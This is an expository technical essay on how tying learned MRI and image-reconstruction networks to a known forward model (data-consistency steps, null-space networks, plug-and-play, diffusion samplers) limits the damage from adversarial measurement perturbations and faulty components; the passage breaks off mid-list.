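# Tying learned components to a known forward model as a defence against adversarial perturbations

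## Forward models, inverse problems and adversarial perturbations

A forward model is a known rule that predicts which measurements a given object would produce. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the object is a slice of a patient's body and the rule comes from the physics of the scanner. Reconstructing the image from the measurements is the reverse task, called an inverse problem. Neural networks can now do this from few measurements, and they outperform older hand-designed methods by most criteria of image quality. But a change to the measurements too small for a person to notice can make a network produce detail that the patient's body does not contain. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation when someone chooses it to cause a large error.

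One possible defence is to use the forward model to compute what the scanner would have recorded from the image a network proposes, and compare that with what the scanner actually recorded. Many reconstruction networks have this comparison built in. How much protection it gives is hard to assess, and the rest of this section defines the terms needed to do so.

A signal x produces measurements y = Ax + e, where A is the forward model and e is noise. A learned component is the trained part of a system that estimates x from y.

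### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the slice varies at each scale and in each direction. The space of these frequencies is called k-space. A Fourier transform turns an image into its k-space data, so one inverse transform would recover the image if the scanner collected every frequency. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) write in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that a complete scan would take several hours, while in practice patients spend only a few minutes in the machine. Scanners therefore skip some frequencies to shorten the scan.

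In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) write the forward model for each receiver coil i as y_i = M F S_i x + noise. S_i weights the image x by how well that coil picks up each location, F is the Fourier transform, and M is a mask that keeps only the chosen frequencies. Their experiments use fourfold acceleration, which keeps about a quarter of the data; clinics often use twofold. Computed tomography (CT) has a different forward model, the Radon transform, which gives the X-ray projections of a body from various directions. CT also limits measurements for a different reason, to reduce the radiation dose.

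### Two unknowns and one sensor

A much smaller case with the same structure has two unknown numbers and a single sensor that reads their sum, so A = [1 1]. If the true values are (3,1), the sensor reads 4, but (2,2) and (1,3) would give the same reading.

The residual is the difference between the measurements and what the forward model predicts from the output, y − A(output). For (5,1) it is 4 − 6 = −2, which is enough to reject that answer. For (1,3) it is zero. An output has exact data consistency if its residual is zero, and approximate data consistency if its residual is within the noise level. If the sensor can be off by 0.1, every pair with a sum between 3.9 and 4.1 has approximate data consistency.

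The null space is the set of changes to x that leave the measurements unchanged. Here it contains every change of the form (t, −t), which raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount. Any signal splits into a measured part, which the measurements determine, and an unmeasured part, which lies in the null space:

(3,1) = (2,2) + (1,−1).

The first term holds the sum and the second holds the difference. All the exactly consistent answers share the measured part, (2,2), and differ only in the unmeasured part. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes null-space components as invisible to the imaging system. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) gives an easy way to compute the unmeasured part in the simplest MRI model, by Fourier-transforming the image, deleting the frequencies that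 the scanner recorded, and transforming back.

Something other than the data has to settle the difference between the two numbers. That is the job of the prior, meaning whatever a method assumes or has learned about which signals are plausible. Classical methods make it explicit by minimising a sum of two terms,

‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x),

where the data-fidelity term on the left penalises the residual, R(x) penalises implausible signals, and λ sets the balance. Suppose R(x) is the squared length of x. The minimiser for the two-unknown example is then 4/(2 + λ) in both places. With λ = 0.1 this gives about (1.90, 1.90) and a residual of 0.19; as λ shrinks, the answer approaches (2,2), which fits the reading perfectly and is wrong by 1 in each number. The usual classical prior in MRI is less crude (it assumes that a few wavelet coefficients describe the image well) but it fills the same gap. So does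 a network. One trained on pairs whose first number is three times the second would return (3,1), and be right. It would also return (3,1) if the truth were (1,3).

Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025) point out in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* that a real scanner with several coils can take more measurements than there are unknowns. The strict null space may then be empty, but some directions still barely affect the measurements. If the example had a second sensor that read one hundredth of the difference, it would read 0.02 for (3,1), and noise of 0.01 would shift the inferred difference by 1. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a generalised null space, which also includes directions that A shrinks too much for anyone to recover stably.

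This sensitivity has a standard measure. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If G is the reconstruction method, it is the smallest L for which

‖G(y + δ) − G(y)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every y and every change δ. The rule "split the reading equally" has L of about 0.71. Now imagine a network that returns (3,1) for a reading of 4.00 and (1.005, 3.005) for a reading of 4.01. Both outputs fit their readings exactly, yet L is at least 280.

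A method with a small, fixed L cannot recover the truth accurately on an ill-posed problem, as Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*. The sensor that records a hundredth of the difference is an example, because any method that recovers the difference has to magnify the reading. Computing the smallest L exactly is also NP-hard, even for a two-layer network, and most work uses estimates and upper bounds instead.

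### Where the error enters

An error can arise in the measurements, the scene or the learned component, and the forward model helps to a different degree in each case.

Perturbed measurements are the standard threat in this literature. The scene produces y, and an attacker or a fault adds δ before the reconstruction method receives it. Auras and colleagues define the worst δ as the one below a set size that changes the reconstruction most. Attackers approximate it by repeatedly adjusting δ in the direction that increases that change. An attack can also aim for a specific result. Buğday and colleagues search for a δ that puts a short white line in the middle of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-number example, if the truth is (3,1) but the reading is 4.1, a method that fits the reading exactly gets the sum wrong by 0.1. Data consistency has passed the attacker's change to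 the measured part without magnifying it.

Perturbing the scene can produce the same reading as perturbing the measurement, but it requires a different response. If the first number rises to 3.1 before the measurement, the reading is again 4.1, but this time fitting it is correct. If the scene changes from (3, 1) to (3.1, 0.9), the reading stays at 4 and no processing of the data can reveal the change.

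When a component is faulty, the measurements are genuine but the learned part returns something wrong. Its training may have gone badly, the patient may be unlike anyone in the training data, or somebody may have tampered with the weights. The forward model is most useful here because the comparison uses data that the component did not produce. The comparison catches (5,1) but misses (1,3). Haltmeier and Hwang similarly divide hallucinations, meaning realistic detail that is absent from the true signal, by whether they contradict the measurements. They regard detail that contradicts the measurements as unacceptable. In their view, detail that fits the measurements without following from them is unavoidable to some extent, and what counts as a proper correction in one class of images can be a hallucination in another.

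This last threat can arise without an attacker. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) cites a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method, on accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had artifacts that the standard scans lacked. In two patients, these artifacts appeared in the temporal lobes and could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same examinations confirmed that there was no lesion. Because the comparison was with slower standard scans, the 84.8% figure reflects the data missing from the accelerated scans as well as the network's effect.

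### Why attack the measurements rather than the image

The best-known early attacks on reconstruction networks searched for a small change r to the image and passed it through the forward model A, so that the network received y + Ar instead of the measurements y. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (Raj, Bresler and Li, 2020) argues for perturbing the measurements directly, because perturbing the image misses several kinds of failure.

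Some perturbations do not correspond to any image. If the two-number example had a second sensor that also read the sum, every possible scene would produce two equal readings, so a change to the scene could only change both by the same amount. Electrical interference could change them separately, for example from (4, 4) to (4.1, 3.9).

Attacking the image instead of the measurement also hides the effect of weak sensors. Raj and colleagues consider a forward model that leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by a tiny factor, with a reconstruction that divides by the same factor. If the factor is 0.01, a change of 0.1 to the second number in the scene shrinks to 0.001 in the measurement and returns to 0.1 in the reconstruction, which is harmless. The same change made directly to the measurement becomes 10 in the reconstruction, an error that an attack on the image would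 not reveal.

Their remaining reason is that the forward model itself can be wrong. If the sensor actually weights the second number by 1.1, the pair (3,1) produces 4.1, while the assumed rule predicts 4. The reconstruction method cannot distinguish this error from a perturbed measurement, and in larger problems there may again be no change in the image that would explain the discrepancy.

The argument seems right within its scope, but measurement attacks also miss some cases. A scene change that lies in the null space of the forward model changes the correct answer but leaves the measurement y unchanged, so a search over δ will never find it.

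Many MRI attacks add their perturbation to an image. This is usually the network's input, the zero-filled image, a crude picture made by transforming the raw data with zeros in place of the skipped frequencies. Saberi and colleagues show that in multi-coil MRI such a perturbation has an exact counterpart in k-space that changes only the recorded frequencies. These attacks therefore count as perturbations of the measurements.

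### Worst cases without an attacker

Darestani and colleagues describe the MRI scanner as a closed system with no explicit adversary. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) mentions insurance fraud as a motive that others have raised for attacks on medical systems, but it focuses on the edge cases that training for average performance neglects. Most researchers in the field justify their attacks similarly, as a way to search for failures that something other than an attacker might trigger.

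Hardware is the most concrete candidate. Darestani and colleagues list failing coils, drift in the main magnet and patient movement, all of which perturb the measurements. Saberi and colleagues study electromagnetic spikes at single points in k-space, which can come from fluctuating power in the scanner's gradient system or poor shielding of the room. Strong spikes leave a visible herringbone pattern across the image. Saberi and colleagues model weaker spikes as an attack that may alter only a few k-space points by a bounded amount, and report that these too can harm a learned reconstruction.

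The argument from ordinary noise is more general but, on its own, weaker. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) is a theoretical study of hallucinations and instability in inverse problems. Saberi and colleagues cite its result that random Gaussian noise, the usual model of thermal noise in MRI, triggers such instabilities with nonzero probability. They add that inputs sampled near a worst-case perturbation also fail, so the bad inputs fill a region rather than isolated points. These findings show that ordinary noise can cause failures but not how often, and the probability could still be too small to matter over the lifetime of every scanner ever built.

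Rare anatomy worries clinicians most, but its link to adversarial perturbations is looser. *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng, Calivá and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that learned methods tend to miss small, rare features such as meniscal tears in the knee. A tear is a change to the scene rather than a perturbation chosen to fool a network. Saberi and colleagues concede that such changes are much harder to simulate than attacks, which is partly why attacks are used as a proxy for them.

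These results do not show that learned methods are worse than the ones they replace. Darestani and colleagues found that a classical sparsity-based method also degrades significantly under perturbations tailored to it. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, reports no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations. Some of the sensitivity comes from the inverse problem itself, since every method has to fill in data the scanner did not measure.

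Saberi and colleagues also report that when an attack targets a network that already contains data-fidelity steps, the output still fits the measurements the network received, and the major changes appear at frequencies the scanner never recorded. In the two-number example, the output would match the measured sum but get the difference wrong. The protection gained by forcing an output to fit the measurements therefore depends on how much of the signal they determine, and on whether anything constrains the learned component in the rest.

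## Ways of tying a learned component to the forward model

Suppose a network receives the reading 4 from the two-number example and returns z = (5,1), which has a residual of −2. A designer can use the residual while training the network, inside the network, at each step of an iterative algorithm, or after the network has finished. These options differ in how much computation they need, how much of the residual they remove, and how they affect the difference between the two numbers, which the sensor did not measure.

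### Training losses

The option that requires the least computation uses the forward model only in training. A designer adds the output's squared residual to the training loss to encourage outputs that fit the measurements. Ordinary training also tends to reduce this residual, because an output equal to the true image fits noise-free measurements. After training, however, the method does not check new outputs against their measurements.

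Vella and Mota (2020), in *Robust Single-Image Super-Resolution via CNNs and TV-TV Minimization*, measured how far the outputs of trained networks depart from the forward model. A super-resolution network enlarges a small photograph, and its forward model is the rule that shrinks a large photograph to a small one. Vella and Mota shrank the outputs of three such networks by a factor of four and compared them with the inputs. Over three test photographs, the length of the residual, which is the difference between the two, ranged from 0.24 to 1.49, even though the same shrinking rule was used in training. In another example, a residual of 0.53 was spread over 15,000 input pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.004 per pixel, or one grey level in 256, which nobody would notice. The greater worry is that nothing limits the error on an unusual input.

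Vella and Mota (2020), in *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems*, also prove a result about networks trained directly on a consistency loss. Let m be the average squared residual on new images and C its largest possible value. For any δ between 0 and m, the probability that a new output has a squared residual of at least δ is no smaller than

1 − exp(−2(m − δ)²/C²).

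So a network that fits new measurements imperfectly on average has some probability of returning an inconsistent output. The bound on that probability is weak, so the measured residuals are better evidence. Since m cannot exceed C, the bound never guarantees a probability above about 86%, and it guarantees only 2% if m is a tenth of C.

Giving the network its own residual as an input does not bind the output either. *Learned gradient descent* does this by computing each new image as

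xₖ₊₁ = CNN(xₖ, Aᵀ(Axₖ − y)),

where CNN is a convolutional network, which applies small trained filters across an image, and Aᵀ is the transpose of A, which spreads each reading back over the unknowns that contributed to it. *A Model-Based Joint Feature Fusion framework for limited-view photoacoustic tomography reconstruction* describes the method for a kind of imaging that uses light-induced sound. The network has the information it needs to fit the measurements, but its output is still whatever the trained weights produce.

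### The penalty step and MoDL

To constrain every output, a system has to run some correction on every output. A mild correction replaces the proposal z with the x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖².

The data-fidelity term pulls x towards the measurements and the other term pulls it towards the proposal. Setting the gradient to zero gives a closed form,

x = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹(Aᵀy + λz),

where I is the identity matrix. For z = (5,1), a reading of 4 and λ = 1, this amounts to solving 2x₁ + x₂ = 9 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 5. The solution is about (4.33, 0.33), which cuts the residual from 2 to 0.67. The step subtracts the same amount from both numbers, so their difference is still 4. If the truth is (3,1), the difference should be 2.

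A larger λ keeps the result closer to the network's output. In this example, the fraction of the residual that remains after the step is λ/(2 + λ). More generally, if A scales some pattern in the image by a factor s, the remaining fraction for that pattern is λ/(s² + λ). The earlier sensor that recorded a hundredth of the difference has s² = 0.0002, so with λ = 1 the step would correct only 0.02% of an error in the difference. Such a small correction makes sense when the reading is noisy, but it also means that weak evidence has little effect on the result of a penalty step.

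Aggarwal, Mani and Jacob (2017), in *MoDL*, made this step part of an unrolled network, meaning one whose layers copy a fixed number of steps of an iterative algorithm. MoDL alternates between

zₖ = D(xₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹(Aᵀy + λzₖ),

where D is a convolutional network that removes noise and the artifacts of missing data. It repeats the pair ten times with the same weights, which keeps the number of trained parameters to 113,929 instead of about 1.14 million. Training compares the last image with the true one and adjusts D and λ together.

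In single-coil MRI the penalty step is simple. At each frequency that the scanner recorded, it takes a weighted average,

(measured value + λ × network's value)/(1 + λ),

and at every other frequency it keeps the network's value. Multi-coil MRI has no such shortcut, so MoDL uses conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that applies A and Aᵀ once per iteration. Ten repetitions with ten solver iterations each would therefore need about a hundred applications of each. The solver has no trained parameters, so training does not have to store its intermediate results, and the extra iterations cost time but almost no memory. Aggarwal and colleagues found that image quality stopped improving after eight to ten repetitions at tenfold acceleration. *MRpro*, an open software framework for MRI, includes a version with five repetitions and a larger network of three million parameters.

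The penalty in MoDL pulls each output towards the measurements but sets no fixed limit on the remaining disagreement. Under MoDL's formula, any λ above zero can leave part of the last proposal's residual in place, and a larger λ leaves more. This contradicts TU Berlin's online textbook chapter *Data-Consistency Layers and MoDL*, which says that MoDL guarantees data consistency by construction and that a larger λ enforces it more tightly. Vella and Mota measured a residual of 0.31 for a trained MoDL network on brain scans at sixfold acceleration.

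### Exact correction

As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalty step approaches

x = z + A⁺(y − Az).

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. It maps measurements to the shortest x that reproduces them, or the shortest of those that come closest if none fits exactly. When the rows of A are linearly independent, A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. For A = [1 1], the shortest pair with sum r is (r/2, r/2), so A⁺ turns the residual of −2 into a correction of (−1, −1), which changes the proposal from (5, 1) to (4, 0).

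The residual is now zero, and the difference is again still 4. Rearranging the formula explains why:

x = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)z.

The term A⁺y is the measured part, which comes entirely from the data. The other term is the unmeasured part of z, which the correction leaves unchanged. The correction can make a correct number wrong. If the truth is (3,1), the proposal's second number was correct, and the correction moves it to 0, but the total error still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

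The pseudoinverse is often simple to compute. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022) give several examples in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*. If A deletes pixels, A⁺ puts the remaining pixels back in place and leaves zeros elsewhere. If A averages the red, green and blue values into one grey value, A⁺ copies that value into all three colours. In single-coil MRI, exact correction replaces the recorded frequencies with their measured values and leaves the rest unchanged, which takes two Fourier transforms. The pseudoinverse is harder to compute for bicubic downsampling, the image-shrinking method that most super-resolution networks train on, because it mixes overlapping neighbourhoods of pixels. Vella and Mota use conjugate gradients for this case.

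An exact fit also passes on all of any error in the measured sum, while a penalty step with λ = 1 passes on two thirds of it.

### Null-space networks

Exact correction lets a network propose anything and then discards part of the proposal. Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2018), in *Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems*, built the same restriction into the network. Their *null-space network* has the form

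L(x) = x + (I − A⁺A)N(x),

where N can be any network and x is a starting image from a classical reconstruction method. The factor I − A⁺A removes everything from N(x) that would change the measurements. It follows that AL(x) = Ax, whatever the weights of N.

In the example, the classical starting image is (2,2), and the projection uses only the difference between N's two outputs. If N returns (5,1), the projection keeps (2, −2) and the result is (4,0), the same as with exact correction. If N returns (101, 99), the projection keeps (1, −1) and the result is the true image, (3,1), even though both outputs are far too large.

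This approach has two practical advantages over correcting the output afterwards. The projection is part of training, so N learns only the component that the projection keeps. The starting image can also come from a method that tolerates noise, and the network then preserves that method's residual instead of forcing it to zero. Schwab and colleagues use this property to prove that, for a suitable class of signals, the reconstructions converge as the noise vanishes.

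Haltmeier and Hwang compared a null-space network with an ordinary network that could change the whole image. Both networks started from the same classical reconstruction of a 64 × 64 image and were trained on pictures of a striped square. The forward model adds up pixel values down each column and records only some of the columns. Accuracy is given in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error where higher is better.

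| Method | Striped squares, as in training | Plain grey squares, new |
|---|---|---|
| Classical starting image | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| Ordinary network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space network | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On unfamiliar images, the ordinary network made its starting image worse, while the null-space network improved it. On familiar images, the null-space network gained almost nothing, probably because most of the error came from noise in the measured part, which the network could not change. The test averaged only 20 toy images per column, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not show how large it would be on a real scanner. Some later designs also allow small corrections to the measured part. Haltmeier and Hwang find these theoretically attractive but say that their numerical advantages have not yet been demonstrated.

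If the forward model has no convenient formula, an iterative solver has to compute the projection in every training pass, so end-to-end training on large images can require a lot of computation.

### Plug-and-play iteration

MoDL and null-space networks both include the forward model during training. A plug-and-play method instead takes a denoiser already trained to remove ordinary noise from images and combines it with whatever forward model the task requires.

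The idea comes from the classical algorithms that minimise ‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x). Many of them alternate between a step that brings Ax closer to the measurements y and a step that makes x more plausible under R. The second step does not use the measurements and mathematically resembles denoising, so a trained denoiser can replace it.

Suppose the denoiser in the two-number example has learned that the first number is usually three times the second, and moves any pair to the nearest pair with that ratio. Starting from (2,2) and alternating with exact correction gives

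- (2.4, 0.8) after denoising, then (2.8, 1.2) after correction
- (2.88, 0.96) after denoising, then (2.96, 1.04) after correction

and so on towards (3,1). The difference grew from 0 towards 2, although no correction step changed it. The denoiser changed it each time, working on a pair that the correction had just altered.

In an iterative method, the measurements therefore influence the unmeasured part, but only through the learned component. An attacker can use this influence to alter the unmeasured part by perturbing the measurements. With a reading of 4.1, the same iteration approaches (3.075, 1.025), so changing the measured sum also moves the difference from 2 to 2.05. The shift is small with this denoiser, but the correction step would not stop a more sensitive denoiser from producing a large one.

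Since the errors shrink as the iteration proceeds, practical versions often switch between denoisers trained for different noise levels. Aggarwal and colleagues built such a version for comparison, with ten denoisers for noise levels from 0.25 down to 0.02, and found that MoDL reconstructed MRI scans better. Their explanation is that the artifacts from missing MRI data do not look like the random noise the denoisers were trained on. Plug-and-play has the advantage of flexibility, because a new scanner setting changes A but not the denoiser.

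The iteration does not by itself guarantee a zero residual, because it may end on a denoising step or use penalty steps throughout. On the three test photographs above, Vella and Mota measured residuals between 0.08 and 0.46 for IRCNN, a plug-and-play method. These were lower than the residuals for the ordinary networks but far from zero.

### Diffusion samplers

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in images with varying noise levels. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. At each step t, the network's noise prediction also yields a rough estimate x̂₀ of the finished image, which can be corrected using the forward model.

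The denoising diffusion null-space model (DDNM) of Wang and colleagues applies exact correction to that estimate. Each step does the following:

1. Compute x̂₀ from the current noisy image.
2. Replace it with A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x̂₀.
3. Mix the result with noise at the next, lower level.

The added noise blurs any mismatch between the measured part and the generated remainder, so the network can adapt the remainder at the next step. The final image has a residual of zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this basic version fails on noisy measurements. Their extended version, DDNM+, scales down the correction to allow for noise.

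Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), introduced by Chung and colleagues in 2022, uses a gradient instead of a projection. It takes an ordinary denoising step to reach x′ₜ₋₁ and then sets

xₜ₋₁ = x′ₜ₋₁ − ζₜ∇‖y − Ax̂₀(xₜ)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the noisy image xₜ and ζₜ sets the step size. The justification comes from Bayes' rule. To sample images that are both plausible and compatible with y, the sampler needs to know how likely y is given the current noisy image. *Constrained Particle Seeking* (2026) explains that the exact answer is an average over every clean image that could lie behind the noisy one, which is too expensive to compute. DPS substitutes the single estimate x̂₀.

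This gradient passes backwards through the network as well as through A. A DPS correction can therefore change the unmeasured part directly, unlike the corrections that turned (5,1) into (4.33, 0.33) and (4,0). *Backward-Consistent Diffusion Sampling for Sparsely Observed PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, adjusting the denoiser's input until the output fits the measurements so that the unmeasured part can change too. Whether it moves closer to the truth depends on what the network has learned about how the measured and unmeasured parts are related.

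DPS does not guarantee that its output fits the measurements exactly. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2024) reports that DPS in practice sets the step size ζₜ to a constant divided by the size of the residual. This cancels the weakening of the gradient near a perfect fit, so the corrections do not shrink with the residual and the sampler may not settle at exactly zero. *DAPS++* (2025) cites findings that DPS behaves more like a search for the single most probable image than like sampling from the images compatible with the measurements. If so, the spread of its outputs is a poor guide to what remains uncertain given the measurements.

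The correction can also interfere with the learned component. *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) notes that consistency steps can push intermediate images away from the kind the network was trained on, which makes sampling unstable and lowers fidelity. The network may then produce worse content for the unmeasured part of the image.

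The other drawback is running time. *NullFlow* (Shi, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on MRI at fourfold acceleration. DPS needed 1,000 network evaluations and 26.9 seconds per image, while NullFlow needed one evaluation and 0.08 seconds. NullFlow fills the null space with random noise, runs the network once, and applies exact correction to the result. Its training keeps the whole path from noise to image within the set of images that satisfy Ax = y.

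NullFlow reached a PSNR of 33.5 dB, against 30.2 dB for DPS. A plain network trained to minimise squared error reached 36.8 dB at the same speed as NullFlow, though NullFlow scored better on a measure of perceptual similarity. The speed is also conditional, since Shi and colleagues assume noiseless measurements and leave forward models that vary between samples for future work.

### Correcting a finished output

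Sometimes the network is a black box whose owner cannot retrain it or open it up. Exact correction still works, since it needs only the output z, the measurements and A. But it leaves the unmeasured part exactly as the network drew it. Vella and Mota proposed a correction that can revise both parts, which they call *TV-TV minimisation*:

minimise ‖x‖_TV + β‖x − z‖_TV subject to Ax = y.

The total variation (TV) of an image is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for images with large flat areas and few edges. The first term favours such images. The second term keeps the edges of x close to those of the network's output, and the constraint requires x to fit the measurements exactly.

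If the two numbers are neighbouring pixels, the objective for z = (5,1) depends only on their difference d and equals |d| + β|d − 4|. If β is above 1, the minimum is at d = 4, which gives (4,0) as before. If β is below 1, the minimum is at d = 0, which gives (2,2) and erases the network's contribution. At β = 1, the value Vella and Mota recommend based on experiments, every d from 0 to 4 is equally good. Such ties matter less in a full image, where each pixel has several neighbours and the measurements link many pixels. But TV-TV minimisation adds a hand-designed preference for flat images in the unmeasured part, and this preference can also be wrong.

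The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixel differences, applies exact correction and reconciles the two results. It is slow. In one example from *Single Image Super-Resolution via CNN Architectures and TV-TV Minimization* (2019), the network took 2 seconds and the correction took 151. In later, larger tests, Vella and Mota report averages from 16 to more than 250 seconds per image, depending on the network and the image set.

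On the brain scans, the correction cut MoDL's residual from 0.31 to about 0.0001 and raised its average PSNR from 39.1 to 46.0 dB. Vella and Mota measured this large gain on 164 slices from one person, with no artificial noise added. An exact fit would be less appropriate with noisier measurements. They also tested CRNN, another MRI network, on heart scans. Its images were poor even though its residual was about 0.000002 before any correction. Their PSNR was only 24.1 dB, partly because the available version had been trained on a single subject.

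Denoising is a special case, because the measurement is the noisy image itself. The forward model is then A = I, and there is no unmeasured part. The penalty formula reduces to

x = y + α(z − y), with α = λ/(1 + λ),

which is a blend of the input and the denoiser's output. Satoh (2026), in *Fidelity-Constrained Anchoring for Black-Box Denoisers*, uses this kind of blend, but chooses α afresh for each part of the image. The method takes the largest α for which the result stays within a set distance of the input. If T is the largest mean squared difference allowed and M is the mean squared difference between the input and the denoiser's output in a 7 × 7 window, then

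α = min(1, √(T/M)).

If the denoiser changes a window by 20 grey levels on average (root mean square) and the limit is 10, the method keeps half the change. It needs no retraining and no second run of the denoiser. Like Vella and Mota, Satoh argues for working on outputs because a training loss cannot ensure that each output meets a fidelity condition. With the blending method, some windows can still exceed the limit, because the formula assumes that α is constant within a window, while the method assigns a different α to each pixel.

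Choosing the limit is harder than enforcing it. At a noise level of 50 grey levels, even the true image differs from the input by about 50. A limit of 25 dB PSNR allows the output to differ from the input by only about 14, so even a perfect denoiser would have to leave in more than 70% of the noise. Satoh found that this limit worked reasonably well at a noise level of 25 but poorly at 50 and 75. In practice, the noise level is unknown. A limit based on the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, was less sensitive to the noise level. Enforcing it has no closed-form solution, but four iterations of a root-finding method were enough, and a single threshold of 0.8 gave reasonable results at all three noise levels.

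## What agreement with the measurements guarantees

Suppose an attacker has replaced a network's weights and can make it return any z at all. The measurements are clean, so y = Ax, and the system ends with the exact correction x̂ = z + A⁺(y − Az). Substituting Ax for y and subtracting the true signal x from both sides gives

x̂ − x = (I − A⁺A)(z − x).

The factor I − A⁺A keeps only the unmeasured part of z − x, so the output's error lies entirely in the null space of A. This holds for every z, including one an attacker chose. A null-space network that starts from A⁺y has the same property for the same reason.

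The guarantee covers every quantity that is a weighted sum of the readings, because x̂ and x would produce the same readings. In the two-number example, it covers the sum and its multiples. In single-coil MRI, it covers every frequency that the scanner recorded. These normally include the zero frequency, which sets the average brightness of the slice, so a compromised network cannot change that average. If a super-resolution system's forward model averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the network cannot change the average of any block, although it can change the 16 individual pixels within it.

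Other quantities, such as the first number or the larger of the two, have no such protection because they are not multiples of the sum. If the compromised network returns (1000, 0), exact correction turns it into (502, −498), which has the right sum but is otherwise absurd. Requiring both numbers to be at least zero would confine each to the range from 0 to 4, but that requirement comes from extra knowledge about the signal, not from the sensor. Whether a scan shows a lesion also usually depends on more than the recorded frequencies.

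With noise e in the measurements, the error gains one term:

x̂ − x = (I − A⁺A)(z − x) + A⁺e.

The new term does not contain z, so even a hostile network cannot increase it.

Approximate data consistency gives a slightly weaker result. If the noise and the output's residual both have length at most ε, then Ax̂ and Ax are each within ε of y, and so within 2ε of each other. With a noise limit of 0.1, the output's sum is within 0.2 of the true sum. This argument does not require A to be linear. Iagaru and colleagues prove a related theorem, which also allows non-linear forward models. In their framework, a false detail can carry over into a reconstruction only if it barely changes the measurements.

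### Penalties and correction budgets

MoDL's penalty step alone gives no comparable bound, because it leaves a fixed fraction of the proposal's residual. In the two-number example with λ = 1, that fraction is a third. If the sensor reads 4 and a compromised network proposes (301, 299), the output sums to about 203.

If an error has no limit, a fixed fraction of it has no limit either. Repeating the step ten times does not change this, because the last step combines the measurements with the network's last proposal, which can be its worst if the network is compromised.

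A designer can restore a bound by limiting the proposal with a fixed rule outside the network. If the rule clips both numbers to the range from 0 to 4, the proposed sum lies between 0 and 8. When the true sum is 4, the output's sum is then off by at most 1.33.

The network in *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems* (Göppel, Frikel and Haltmeier, 2023) adds a correction to a classical starting image. The component of the correction in the forward model's null space can have any size, while the rest may change the predicted measurements by at most a budget β. If the starting image has a residual of at most δ, the output therefore has a residual of at most δ + β. For example, if the measurement is the sum of two values, a network that starts from (2,2) with a budget of 0.1 keeps the sum between 3.9 and 4.1 whatever its weights.

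Some change is allowed because strict agreement can be too restrictive when the measurements are noisy or the forward model is slightly wrong, as Haltmeier and Hwang point out. Allowing more change lets a good network repair more of these errors, but also lets a bad one do more damage to the measured part.

### Perturbed measurements and weak sensors

If an attacker adds δ to the readings, requiring the output to agree with them exactly shifts its measured part by A⁺δ. The shift is mild for the sensor that reads the sum, as the earlier examples showed.

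A weak sensor makes this much worse. With the second sensor from earlier added, which reads 0.01 times the difference, the true pair (3,1) produces the readings 4 and 0.02. If an attacker adds 0.02 to the second reading, it becomes 0.04, which implies a difference of 4. The only pair that fits both readings is then (4,0). The answer has moved by (1,−1), a distance of about 1.41, or about 71 times the size of the perturbation. In general, if A scales a pattern by s, A⁺ magnifies a perturbation in that pattern by 1/s. Here s is about 0.014.

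The learned component does not contribute to this error. Two sensors determine two numbers, so the null space contains only zero, and exact correction returns (4,0) whatever the network proposes, even if it proposes the true pair.

A penalty step is less sensitive to perturbations. With the proposal held fixed, it multiplies a perturbation by s/(s² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). For λ = 1 that limit is one half, and the attack on the weak sensor would change the difference by only 0.0004. The drawback, as before, is that genuine evidence from the weak sensor has just as little effect. A designer therefore has to choose whether to trust the sensor or the prior for each weakly measured pattern.

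Bhadra and colleagues make that choice explicit with a *truncated pseudoinverse*, which ignores every pattern for which 1/s is at least a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10, the pseudoinverse in the example keeps the sum and drops the difference, which becomes part of the generalised null space. The guarantee against a compromised network then covers only the sum, but no perturbation of the readings can grow more than tenfold in that part.

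Real scanners have weak directions of this kind. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked three conventional methods that contain no neural network:

- CG-SENSE, which fits the image to the data by least squares
- GRAPPA, which estimates missing frequencies from recorded ones nearby
- compressed sensing with a wavelet prior

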